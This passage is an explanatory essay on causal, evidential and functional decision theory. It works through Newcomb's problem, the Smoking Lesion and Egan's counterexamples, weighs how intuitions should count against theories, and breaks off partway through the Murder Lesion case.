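# Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory and the Case for Functional Decision Theory

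## The three theories and how each values an act

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Decision theorists take her aims and beliefs as given and ask which available act serves those aims best. Most agree that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they have argued for more than fifty years about how to calculate it. The disagreement arises over acts that are a sign of something good or bad without causing it.

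Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act helps to produce it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, the agent should choose the output of their decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, given everything that procedure affects, which may include things outside the agent's own head. Critics of CDT describe cases in which an agent who follows it seems to act irrationally, and some of them propose FDT as the replacement. Judging these cases requires calculating how each theory values an act.

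In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb in which Richard Jeffrey's account of expected utility, later called EDT, conflicts with the principle of dominance. Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others developed CDT in response, and the two theories became rivals. According to the online essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, FDT developed almost entirely outside universities, in exchanges between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others on the website LessWrong. Its main statements are *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein.

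### Credence, utility and expected utility

An agent's credence in a claim is her confidence that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how good she considers an outcome. It differs from money because £1,000 has more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, a point that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits to Daniel Bernoulli. The dilemmas below use dollar payoffs only because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that a dollar stands for a unit of utility, so a million dollars is exactly a thousand times as good as a thousand.

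The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the example of someone who is going for a walk, thinks the chance of rain is 20%, and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. A dry walk with free hands has utility 10, a dry walk with an umbrella 8, a wet walk with an umbrella 2, and a wet walk without one −5. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so she should leave it at home.

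Rain and no rain are the *states*, the ways the world might be, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. The sum was easy because the chance of rain is 20% whatever the walker does. Often the chances depend on the act, and a table that ignores this can mislead. A student in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in either case she would rather have had fun than have studied. She concludes that she should not study.

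Her argument appeals to dominance, the principle that you should choose one act over another if it does better in every state. Almost nobody disputes this principle, but she was wrong to apply it to states that depend on what she does. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, and the utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

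So dominance reasoning needs states that are independent of the act. "Independent" can mean either that the act gives no evidence about which state obtains or that it has no causal influence on which state obtains. Defenders of CDT use the causal meaning. One act causally dominates another when it does better in every state of the world that the agent's act does not causally affect. Not studying does not causally dominate studying, because studying affects whether the student passes.

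### Three sets of weights

Write u(a, s) for the utility of doing act a when the state is s, and P for the agent's credences. In each theory the value of an act is a sum over the possible states, and the three sums differ only in the probability that multiplies each utility:

- EDT: value of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- CDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)
- FDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(my decision procedure outputs a)) × u(a, s)

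P(s | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the credence the agent would have in s if she learned that she had done a. It reflects every correlation she believes holds between act and state, whatever explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, and so raises its conditional probability, though no toss influences another. An EDT agent uses evidence of this sort to choose, which Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981) calls "managing the news". The EDT formula applies only to acts that the agent gives some chance of doing, because probabilities conditional on an act are undefined if she is certain that she will not do it.

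CDT starts from an observation by Gibbard and Harper (1981) in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that a person facing a major decision rationally asks what would happen if she performed each act. The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is one way to make that question exact. The agent pictures her situation as a graph, with a node for each thing that bears on the outcome and an arrow from each cause to its effects. She then evaluates an act in two steps, which Barnett calls intervening and propagating in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. First, she sets the node for her act to the value *a*, ignoring whatever would normally have determined it. Then she follows the arrows forward and recalculates the probability of everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

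The two kinds of probability differ when a stranger visits a doctor. Learning that he went makes it more likely that he is ill, because illness leads people to see doctors. Supposing that someone sent him there regardless of how he felt does not make illness more likely, assuming the visit itself doesn't make him ill. In symbols, P(ill | visit) is higher than P(ill), while P(ill | do(visit)) equals P(ill).

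Lewis formulated the same theory without graphs, using dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. One might begin "If I study I will pass, and if I don't I will fail", and another "I will pass either way". The agent cannot choose which hypothesis is true, so she assigns a credence to each, works out how well each act would do under each, and averages the results for each act, weighted by those credences. Others built CDT from conditionals or from lists of the factors outside the agent's influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions recommend the same acts whenever a case meets their background assumptions, and the differences between them do not affect the three dilemmas below.

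### Subjunctive dependence and the twin

An FDT agent also intervenes on a graph, but she sets the node for the output of her decision procedure rather than the node for her physical act. The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". The arrows in her graph represent logical connections as well as causal ones.

Things other than the act itself can depend on a procedure's output, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain with calculators. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. A fault in either could make the answers differ, but if both work they must agree, because both answers depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function in this way, their behaviour *subjunctively depends*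 on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of this. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something different if it had displayed something different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

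An agent may be related to a copy of herself, or to an accurate prediction of her, in the same way the two calculators are related to each other. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is the clearest example. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

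A CDT agent notes that her choice can't causally affect her twin's. Let p be her credence that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p, so she defects. An FDT agent regards her own reasoning and her twin's as the same procedure run twice. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She ignores the outcomes in which the two choose differently, because the same procedure can't give two answers to the same question, so she cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her own cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates.

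This reasoning requires an FDT agent to ask what would be true if a function had an output that it logically cannot have. Philosophers call such conditionals counterlogicals, and FDT's proponents admit that they lack a full theory of them.

The theories also differ in how they handle observations, which the FDT formula does not show. EDT and CDT agents update their beliefs on what they have seen, then evaluate their acts using those beliefs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, an FDT agent uses an observation to identify which output she is choosing, which is the one her procedure returns when given that observation. She does not treat the observation as fixed if it depends on that output. This difference has large consequences when an agent can see what a predictor has done, but in the cases discussed here she does not see this.

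### Newcomb's problem

Gibbard, Harper and Lewis noticed that each prisoner in the twin case faces a form of Newcomb's problem, with the twin as the predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has correctly predicted 99% of such choices in the past. She put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has since left, and B is already full or empty.

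| | B is full (predictor expected one-boxing) | B is empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an EDT agent, taking only B is strong evidence that B is full. Her credence in a full box is 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing, and so:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
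- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has the higher expected value by $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point mistakenly print $999,000 for the one-boxing figure. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) does the same calculation correctly.) With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. The two options break even at an accuracy of 50.05% with these payoffs, so an EDT agent will take one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip.

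For a CDT agent there are two dependency hypotheses to consider. Either B is full, in which case one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, or B is empty, in which case they would yield nothing and $1,000. Her choice has no influence on which of these is true. On her causal graph the box is not downstream of the act, and setting the act by hand leaves the probability of a full box where it was. Call it p:

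- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. It causally dominates one-boxing, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Defenders of two-boxing sometimes illustrate this by imagining a friend who can see into B and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes.

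An FDT agent sets the output of her decision procedure, and her graph has arrows from that output to both her act and the prediction. The arrow to the prediction requires only that the prediction rest on an accurate representation of how she decides, not that the predictor run a copy of her. B is full with probability 0.99 if the procedure outputs "one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "two boxes". The EDT agent uses the same probabilities, so the values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and the FDT agent takes one box.

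She does not change her mind at the last moment and take the other thousand too, even though she knows she is about to take one box and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning a different answer. The predictor was predicting that procedure, so in the imagined case it has probably left B empty. She refuses to vary her act while holding fixed the function that produces it, much as one would refuse to imagine a sound calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048. She reasons this way without believing that her choice sends any signal into the past.

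Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot settle whether to take one box or two. If one holds fixed the link between the prediction and the agent's decision procedure, rather than the contents of the box, then switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off, so two-boxing does not dominate. That seems right, but a causal decision theorist will answer that the contents of the box are already settled and so should be held fixed. The two sides therefore still disagree about what to hold fixed.

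FDT treats a prediction as linked to an agent's choice only if the prediction actually depends on her decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides.

Opinion on the problem remains divided. One-boxers point out that they tend to end up richer, and two-boxers reply that they were offered less to begin with. Even Jeffrey, the architect of EDT, thought CDT gave the right answer, according to *Preface to this edition* (2016), a short memoir of the dispute by one of the founders of CDT.

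### The Smoking Lesion

In the Smoking Lesion, a similar correlation has a different source, an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does not cause cancer in this imaginary world. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her whether or not she dies soon, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

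The usual EDT calculation assumes she believes that people who smoke have the lesion and people who refrain do not. Her credence that she will avoid the cancer is then 0.99 conditional on refraining and 0.01 conditional on smoking.

- refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- smoking: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the EDT agent refrains from smoking. She would refrain even if the link between smoking and the cancer were much weaker. Since the cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, she refrains as long as smoking raises her credence in the cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With no link she would smoke, so the result depends entirely on the assumption that there is one.

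The assumption is awkward because, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves observe, if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and she would have no correlation to worry about. For her beliefs to be accurate, the people around her must decide in some other way, and she must know neither this nor her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and keep it for its historical importance.

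On the CDT agent's graph, the lesion is a cause of smoking, and smoking does not cause the cancer. If c is her credence that she will get the cancer, refraining is worth (1 − c) × $1,000,000 and smoking is worth the same plus $1,000. Smoking causally dominates refraining, so she smokes. For EDT and CDT, this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with "refrain" in place of "take one box" and "no cancer" in place of "B is full". Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take one box and refrain or take both boxes and smoke.

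An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Her graphs for the two problems have different shapes, so relabelling one does not produce the other. The predictor works from a representation of how she decides, so an arrow runs from her decision procedure to the prediction. No such arrow runs to the lesion, because the lesion doesn't represent anything. If her procedure had produced the other choice, her arteries and her chance of cancer, c, would have been the same, so the options differ only by the $1,000.

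In Yudkowsky and Soares's more careful model, the gain is smaller. The lesion works by changing what the agent wants. If she has it, she runs the procedure of someone who values smoking at $1,000, and otherwise she runs that of someone who mildly dislikes it. She cannot tell which she is running. The output of the smoking-lover's procedure controls her act only if she has the lesion, so if her credence that she has it is p, the advantage of smoking is p × $1,000. At a one-in-five chance of the lesion, that is $200, which is still enough for her to smoke.

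## When a counterexample defeats a decision theory

Many philosophers gave up EDT because of its verdict in the Smoking Lesion, where it advises someone to forgo a pleasure that does her no harm. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, describes himself as one of them. In his reconstruction, the argument is that the correct theory of rational decision won't endorse an irrational act, but EDT does, so EDT is not the correct theory. He presents new cases in which he thinks CDT endorses irrational acts, and concludes by the same reasoning that CDT isn't correct either.

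Let T be a decision theory, C a case and A an act. Arguments of this kind have the form:

1. T prescribes A in C.
2. A is irrational in C.
3. So T is false.

The argument is valid as long as a true theory of rational choice never prescribes an irrational act, which hardly anyone disputes. One counterexample is enough to refute T, however many other cases T gets right. A defender of T therefore has to deny that T prescribes A, argue that A is rational, or reject C as incoherent or underdescribed.

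### Ways to resist

It can be surprisingly hard to say what a theory prescribes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Someone who is certain that determinism is true must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, makes it inevitable that she keeps her arm down. Her payoffs are:

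| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

She knows that P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down. If she raises it she will lose $1, and if she keeps it down she will win $1, so Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down. But she can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability p for P when evaluating either act. Raising her arm is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so according to CDT she should raise it, whatever p is.

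A causal decision theorist can reply that this calculation relies on an account of what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and that CDT need not accept that account. On the usual account, the past would have been the same and a tiny violation of the laws of nature would have let her arm move. On a rival account, the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. CDT combined with the rival account tells her to keep her arm down. Kment grants this but constructs another bet, on whether the laws together with yesterday's state *as it actually was* make it inevitable that she keeps her arm down. That description picks out the same state whatever she does, and the rival account holds the laws fixed, so even with that account CDT tells her to raise her arm. Gallow is more optimistic about CDT and argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some of the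 problems raised for it are really problems for theories of what would happen under a supposition. That may be right, but it helps CDT only if some such theory gives the right answer in all of these bets.

Supporters of a theory can also disagree about its verdict. In Death in Damascus, Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities someone will choose, and tells her that he will meet her there tomorrow. As she grows confident of going to one city, CDT favors the other. The philosopher James Joyce thinks she should revise her credences until they settle, and that CDT then permits either choice. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT at that point determines only what she should believe about her own act, not which act is rational. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also mentions the option that CDT gives no verdict, but sets it aside because a general theory of rational action should give one. A critic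 of CDT needs a case that works against each version, or has to say which version she is attacking.

Other defenders accept that the theory prescribes the act and argue that the act is rational. Most causal decision theorists defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem this way, and they blame the predictor for two-boxers' smaller winnings. Such a defence is more convincing when it explains why the act seemed irrational, as theirs does.

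Finally, one can reject the case. The Smoking Lesion is vulnerable to this because the agent's beliefs about the people around her are hard to make sense of. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, collects similar complaints about Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie held that no conceivable situation satisfies everything we would naturally take the story to specify. José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who uses the problem to describe a case fully and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities it needs. Isaac Levi thought the phrase "highly accurate" left the problem unspecified. For example, suppose that 99 in every 100 people take both boxes. A predictor who always predicts two-boxing will be right 99% of the time, but taking one box is then no evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. EDT's usual calculation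 requires the predictor to be 99% accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately, and Neal stipulates equal accuracy for the two groups.

Neal responds by specifying how the predictor works. If it uses present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns, it could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but he thinks one should clearly take both. Near-perfect prediction, he argues, would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the simulation. The simulation's choice causally affects what goes into the box, so CDT recommends one-boxing. One may doubt the claim about consciousness, but Neal is right that details about the predictor can change what CDT recommends. A counterexample needs enough detail to settle both what the theory prescribes and what the reader is judging.

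A far-fetched counterexample is less flawed than an incoherent one. A theory of rational choice should give good advice to anyone who believes she is in the situation described, even if nobody ever will be. A better objection to far-fetched cases is that our intuitions about them may be unreliable.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A judgement that an act is irrational is *defeasible*, meaning that further considerations can overturn it even if it is well supported. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, distinguish two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence doesn't support the belief, whether or not it is true. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you she painted it white, you have a rebutting defeater for your belief that it is red. If you learn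 instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater, because the wall may still be red but its looking red is no longer much reason to think so.

In Psychopath Button, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Egan judges that pressing would be irrational and argues that CDT implies Paul should press. A strong independent argument for CDT would be a rebutting defeater for Egan's judgement, because it would give a reason to think that pressing is rational. Evidence that readers condemn pressing only because they have misread the case, perhaps by assuming that the button turns people into psychopaths, would be an undercutting defeater. It would leave open whether Paul should press, but the case would no longer count against CDT.

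A rebutting argument has to be strong to save a theory. If the premises of a counterexample are true, the theory is false, so one's credence in the theory and one's credence that all the premises are true can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 95% confident that CDT tells Paul to press, and 95% confident that pressing is irrational, must be at least 90% confident that both are true, and so at most 10% confident in CDT. CDT's simplicity or its success elsewhere can raise that figure only by making her less confident in one of the premises. Likewise, someone who is 80% confident in CDT on other grounds can be at most 20% confident that both premises are true. Neither can determine by logic alone which credence to revise, so it matters where the intuition that pressing is irrational comes from.

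### Elementary intuitions

An *elementary intuition* is a judgement that an act is good or bad, made without relying on any decision theory. "Do not do what you expect to harm you" is about as elementary as a general rule can be. Egan's slightly more careful version is that when you have two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He allows an exception for long shots, since an act that will probably turn out badly can be worth doing if the prize is good enough.

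"Never choose a causally dominated act" is much more theoretical. Applying it means holding fixed whatever the act can't affect, and the three theories disagree about whether to do that. A two-boxer who cites the rule against one-boxing is therefore assuming much of what is in dispute. The two rules can also conflict. In Ahmed's bet, raising your arm wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false, while keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. Raising it causally dominates keeping it down, yet anyone who raises her arm knows that she will lose money and would have won money by keeping it down. Kment concludes that the dominance rule holds only in a restricted form.

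A causal decision theorist might object that Egan's rule also depends on theory, because "expect" is ambiguous. Before he decides, Paul may think that he probably isn't a psychopath, and so expect that pressing would do him no harm. But on the supposition that he presses, he expects to die. Pressing violates Egan's rule only if we use this second expectation, which, according to CDT, Paul shouldn't use. The objection is fair against the rule, but it has less force against the judgement that Paul shouldn't press, which a reader can make without having thought about either kind of expectation. Judgements seem to be elementary to different degrees, and those about particular acts tend to be more elementary than the rules we use to explain them.

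Egan tries to obtain such judgements directly by asking readers, after each case, to set aside their theoretical commitments, put themselves in the agent's situation, and consider what they would do and whether they would think themselves irrational for doing it. This should discourage a causal decision theorist from reporting her theory's verdict as an intuition, but it can't undo the effect of years of training on what seems obvious to her.

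In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares turn from Newcomb's problem to unstable cases, in which becoming more confident that one will choose an act makes another act look better. Their reason is that unstable cases produce "more univocal intuitive verdicts" and so supply "probative data" for choosing between theories. If people do agree more about unstable cases, those cases are better evidence than Newcomb's problem, though a widely shared verdict could still be wrong.

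### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often handle conflicts between theories and intuitions by seeking reflective equilibrium, a method best known from John Rawls's work in ethics. One starts with judgements about cases and general principles that seem plausible, and looks for conflicts between them. Any judgement or principle can be revised, so one revises whichever has less support and repeats the process until everything fits together.

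On this approach, a counterexample is not always enough to reject a theory. If every rival has worse counterexamples, it may be reasonable to keep the theory and give up the intuition. Egan, by contrast, rejects both CDT and EDT and admits that he has no theory to replace them.

### The objection that this is backwards

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that intuitions about what to choose should not count for or against a theory in this way. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but it seemed very intuitive that he should play, and he concludes from this that he should assign a high probability to winning. The friend has things the wrong way round, because the probabilities should determine whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists do something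 similar when they choose a theory to fit their verdicts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What justifies a verdict is reasons, that is, considerations about the situation that make an act worth choosing.
2. The verdict that one should do A only asserts that one has decisive reasons to do A.
3. So an intuition in favour of the verdict adds nothing to those reasons, and can't directly justify the act or a theory that prescribes it.
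4. Such intuitions can help us to discover candidate reasons, which we should then assess on their own merits.

DiGiovanni accepts going back and forth between cases and principles as a way of finding reasons, but he objects to the more common understanding of reflective equilibrium, in which verdicts and principles justify each other. As an example, he quotes Rechnitzer's (2022) analysis of the trolley problem. Her starting judgements include the verdict that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. Reversing that verdict would be the easiest way to make her commitments consistent, but she keeps it because the intuition behind it is so strong. DiGiovanni would ask what reason the bystander has for diverting the trolley.

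DiGiovanni applies the method to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where he too has a strong intuition that one should cooperate. He finds two possible reasons to do so. The first, from EDT, is that cooperating is good evidence that one's twin cooperates. This looks like managing the news, which seemed to be what was wrong with refraining in the Smoking Lesion. The second is that an agent can in some sense bring about an outcome without physically causing it. FDT supplies a version of this reason by identifying the agent with her decision procedure. But DiGiovanni thinks of himself as a human being rather than an algorithm, and he wants an independent argument before he changes his mind. Adopting FDT's picture of the agent because it recommends cooperating would repeat the gambler's mistake. He cites *Cheating Death in Damascus* as an example of this mistake, since it introduces that picture and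 then argues for FDT mainly by showing that it gets various cases right.

By contrast, DiGiovanni approves of Wolfgang Spohn's argument for one-boxing. Spohn suggests that someone deliberating in front of the boxes is discovering what she was committed to all along. If so, her commitment influenced the prediction, and even CDT recommends taking one box. DiGiovanni does not necessarily accept this conclusion, but the argument gives a reason for one-boxing that doesn't depend on how attractive one-boxing seems.

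Perhaps the best reply to DiGiovanni distinguishes reasons for acting from reasons for believing. Suppose an engineer tells you not to cross a bridge but doesn't explain why. Her warning is good evidence that crossing is a bad idea, though it isn't what makes it a bad idea. It is also good evidence against any theory on which the bridge is safe. An intuition about a case could be evidence against a decision theory in the same way, even if we can't yet say what makes the act irrational.

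DiGiovanni anticipates this reply and answers that the strength of such evidence depends on the intuition's track record. We get plenty of practice with verdicts whose reasons are easy to state, because we find those reasons quickly, but when a reason is hard to state, we may go for years without knowing whether there was one. He struggles to think of cases where a good reason eventually emerged. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who treats a verdict as strong evidence of reasons that nobody has articulated.

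This objection seems good for cases involving exact duplicates and near-perfect predictors, since nobody has had much practice with those. It is weaker against elementary intuitions. People get constant feedback on whether they are better off avoiding what they expect to harm them. Paul's reason not to press the button is also easy to state: if he presses it, it will probably kill him. DiGiovanni offers "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, you should prefer A" as a reason that seems to need no further support. A critic of CDT can argue from a similar principle without mentioning the verdict, although she will then have to defend her reading of "expect". So the objection weakens the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma as support for FDT more than it weakens Egan's case against CDT.

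Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, put a lot of weight on certain verdicts without asking for reasons behind them. One might defend this by analogy with perception. If there seems to be a table in front of you, you are entitled to believe that there is one unless you have a defeater. DiGiovanni grants this about tables, but a verdict, unlike a perception of a table, is a claim that one has reasons for something. He regards his own argument as a defeater for intuitive verdicts. It is an undercutting defeater, since it doesn't imply that any particular verdict is false.

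He acknowledges that his position has drawbacks. It would arguably undermine most "money pump" arguments, which are criticisms of a set of preferences on the grounds that acting on them over several choices leads to a sure loss. He also has to explain why reasons don't need further reasons. He suggests that some are compelling in themselves, or that reasons can support one another, as long as intuitive verdicts aren't part of the mutual support.

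### How widely people share the intuitions

A commenter on a copy of *How to not do decision theory backwards* raises the further problem that if the correct theory is the one that best fits our intuitions, and people's intuitions differ, there may be no single correct theory. How serious this is depends on how much people disagree.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 survey by PhilPapers, a research index for philosophy, 31.4% of 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 21.3% towards one, and 47.4% gave another answer. In 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the figures were 39.0% for two boxes, 31.2% for one and 30.8% for other answers. The 2020 percentages are of 1,071 respondents and exclude 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists favoured two-boxing much more strongly, with 73% of 48 decision theorists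 choosing two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The surveys can't show whether expertise led these specialists to the right answer or taught them to find CDT's answer intuitive, or whether they were drawn to the field because they already found it intuitive.

Experiments on people without philosophical training avoid that difficulty. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) reviews three earlier sets of results and adds two new studies. In 1974, readers of *Scientific American* sent in their choices after Martin Gardner discussed the problem in the magazine. MacCrimmon and Larson ran a small controlled study in 1979. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program that used a database, to discourage the thought that a choice might affect the past.

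| Study | Participants | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner's readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Greene and colleagues, study 1 | 99 | 85% |
| Greene and colleagues, study 2 | 92 | 34% |

In both studies by Greene and colleagues, a game-show host offers the participant $1,000. A machine has already put $1,000,000 in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse, and it has made two million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing. In the second study, participants were also told that the machine bases its prediction on information it collected before the show. They answered comprehension questions about all four outcomes, while participants in the first study were asked only about the two in which the machine is right. A majority one-boxed in the first study, but 66%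 two-boxed in the second.

Greene and colleagues suspect that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that thinking about wrong predictions stops them from doing so. If so, this is an undercutting defeater for the one-boxing intuition, because people who one-box for this reason are not responding to Newcomb's problem. Even a slight suspicion of causal influence would matter, since with the standard payoffs CDT itself recommends one box to anyone whose credence that her choice controls the contents is above one in a thousand.

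But the studies don't establish that explanation. The researchers also switched recruitment websites, so three things changed at once. They excluded about 71% of participants each time, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. One could also argue that the new questions bias people towards two-boxing by drawing attention to errors that the machine has never been known to make.

The two-boxers in the second study give CDT less support than one might expect from their number. Causal decision theorists usually say they would be glad to learn that they had taken one box, since they would then probably be rich, but that this is no reason to take one box. Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking up unable to remember their choice, and 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had two-boxed. Those 56 agreed with CDT's verdict without drawing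 the distinction its defenders use to justify it.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used real money. Box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. In their first two studies, with 801 participants, between 41% and 45% took only box B when they believed that an AI system had predicted their choice. When a random device filled the box, between 15% and 26% did so, although all three decision theories recommend taking both boxes in that case. Some one-boxing in experiments like this is therefore probably due to confusion or carelessness. EDT does not explain the rest very well. With these payoffs, it recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time, and participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $1.86 and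 two-boxing $2.14.

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem therefore seem too divided, and too sensitive to presentation, to be strong evidence against any of the theories. These experiments did not cover unstable cases. Egan says that some people lack the intuition he wants in one of his two main cases, but his informal impression is that "pretty much everyone" seems to have it in Psychopath Button. Levinstein and Soares's claim that unstable cases produce more agreement still needs to be tested in experiments like those on Newcomb's problem.

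## Acts that are evidence of their own bad effects: Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button

Egan rests his argument against CDT mainly on two cases. In Psychopath Button, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. In both cases, doing the act would give the agent strong evidence that it will turn out badly, but CDT evaluates the act using the agent's credences from before acting.

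### The two cases

If Mary shoots Alfred and hits him, things will go very well for her. If she misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about attempts on his life. If she doesn't shoot, her life will go on tolerably. She has been practising and Alfred is a large, slow-moving target, so she is confident she would hit him. But she also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and spoils their aim. Most people who shoot have this lesion, so most of them miss.

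Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives the case exact figures. In his version Alfred is a despot, and the agent cares only about whether shooting him would leave her fellow citizens better off. Shooting has utility −30 if she has the lesion, because she will miss, and 10 if she lacks it, because she will hit. Refraining has utility 0. She is a random member of a population in which 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and of those who lack it, 10% do. In a typical group of 100 people, the numbers are:

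| | Has the lesion | Lacks the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 16 (all miss) | 8 (all hit) |
| Refrains | 4 | 72 |

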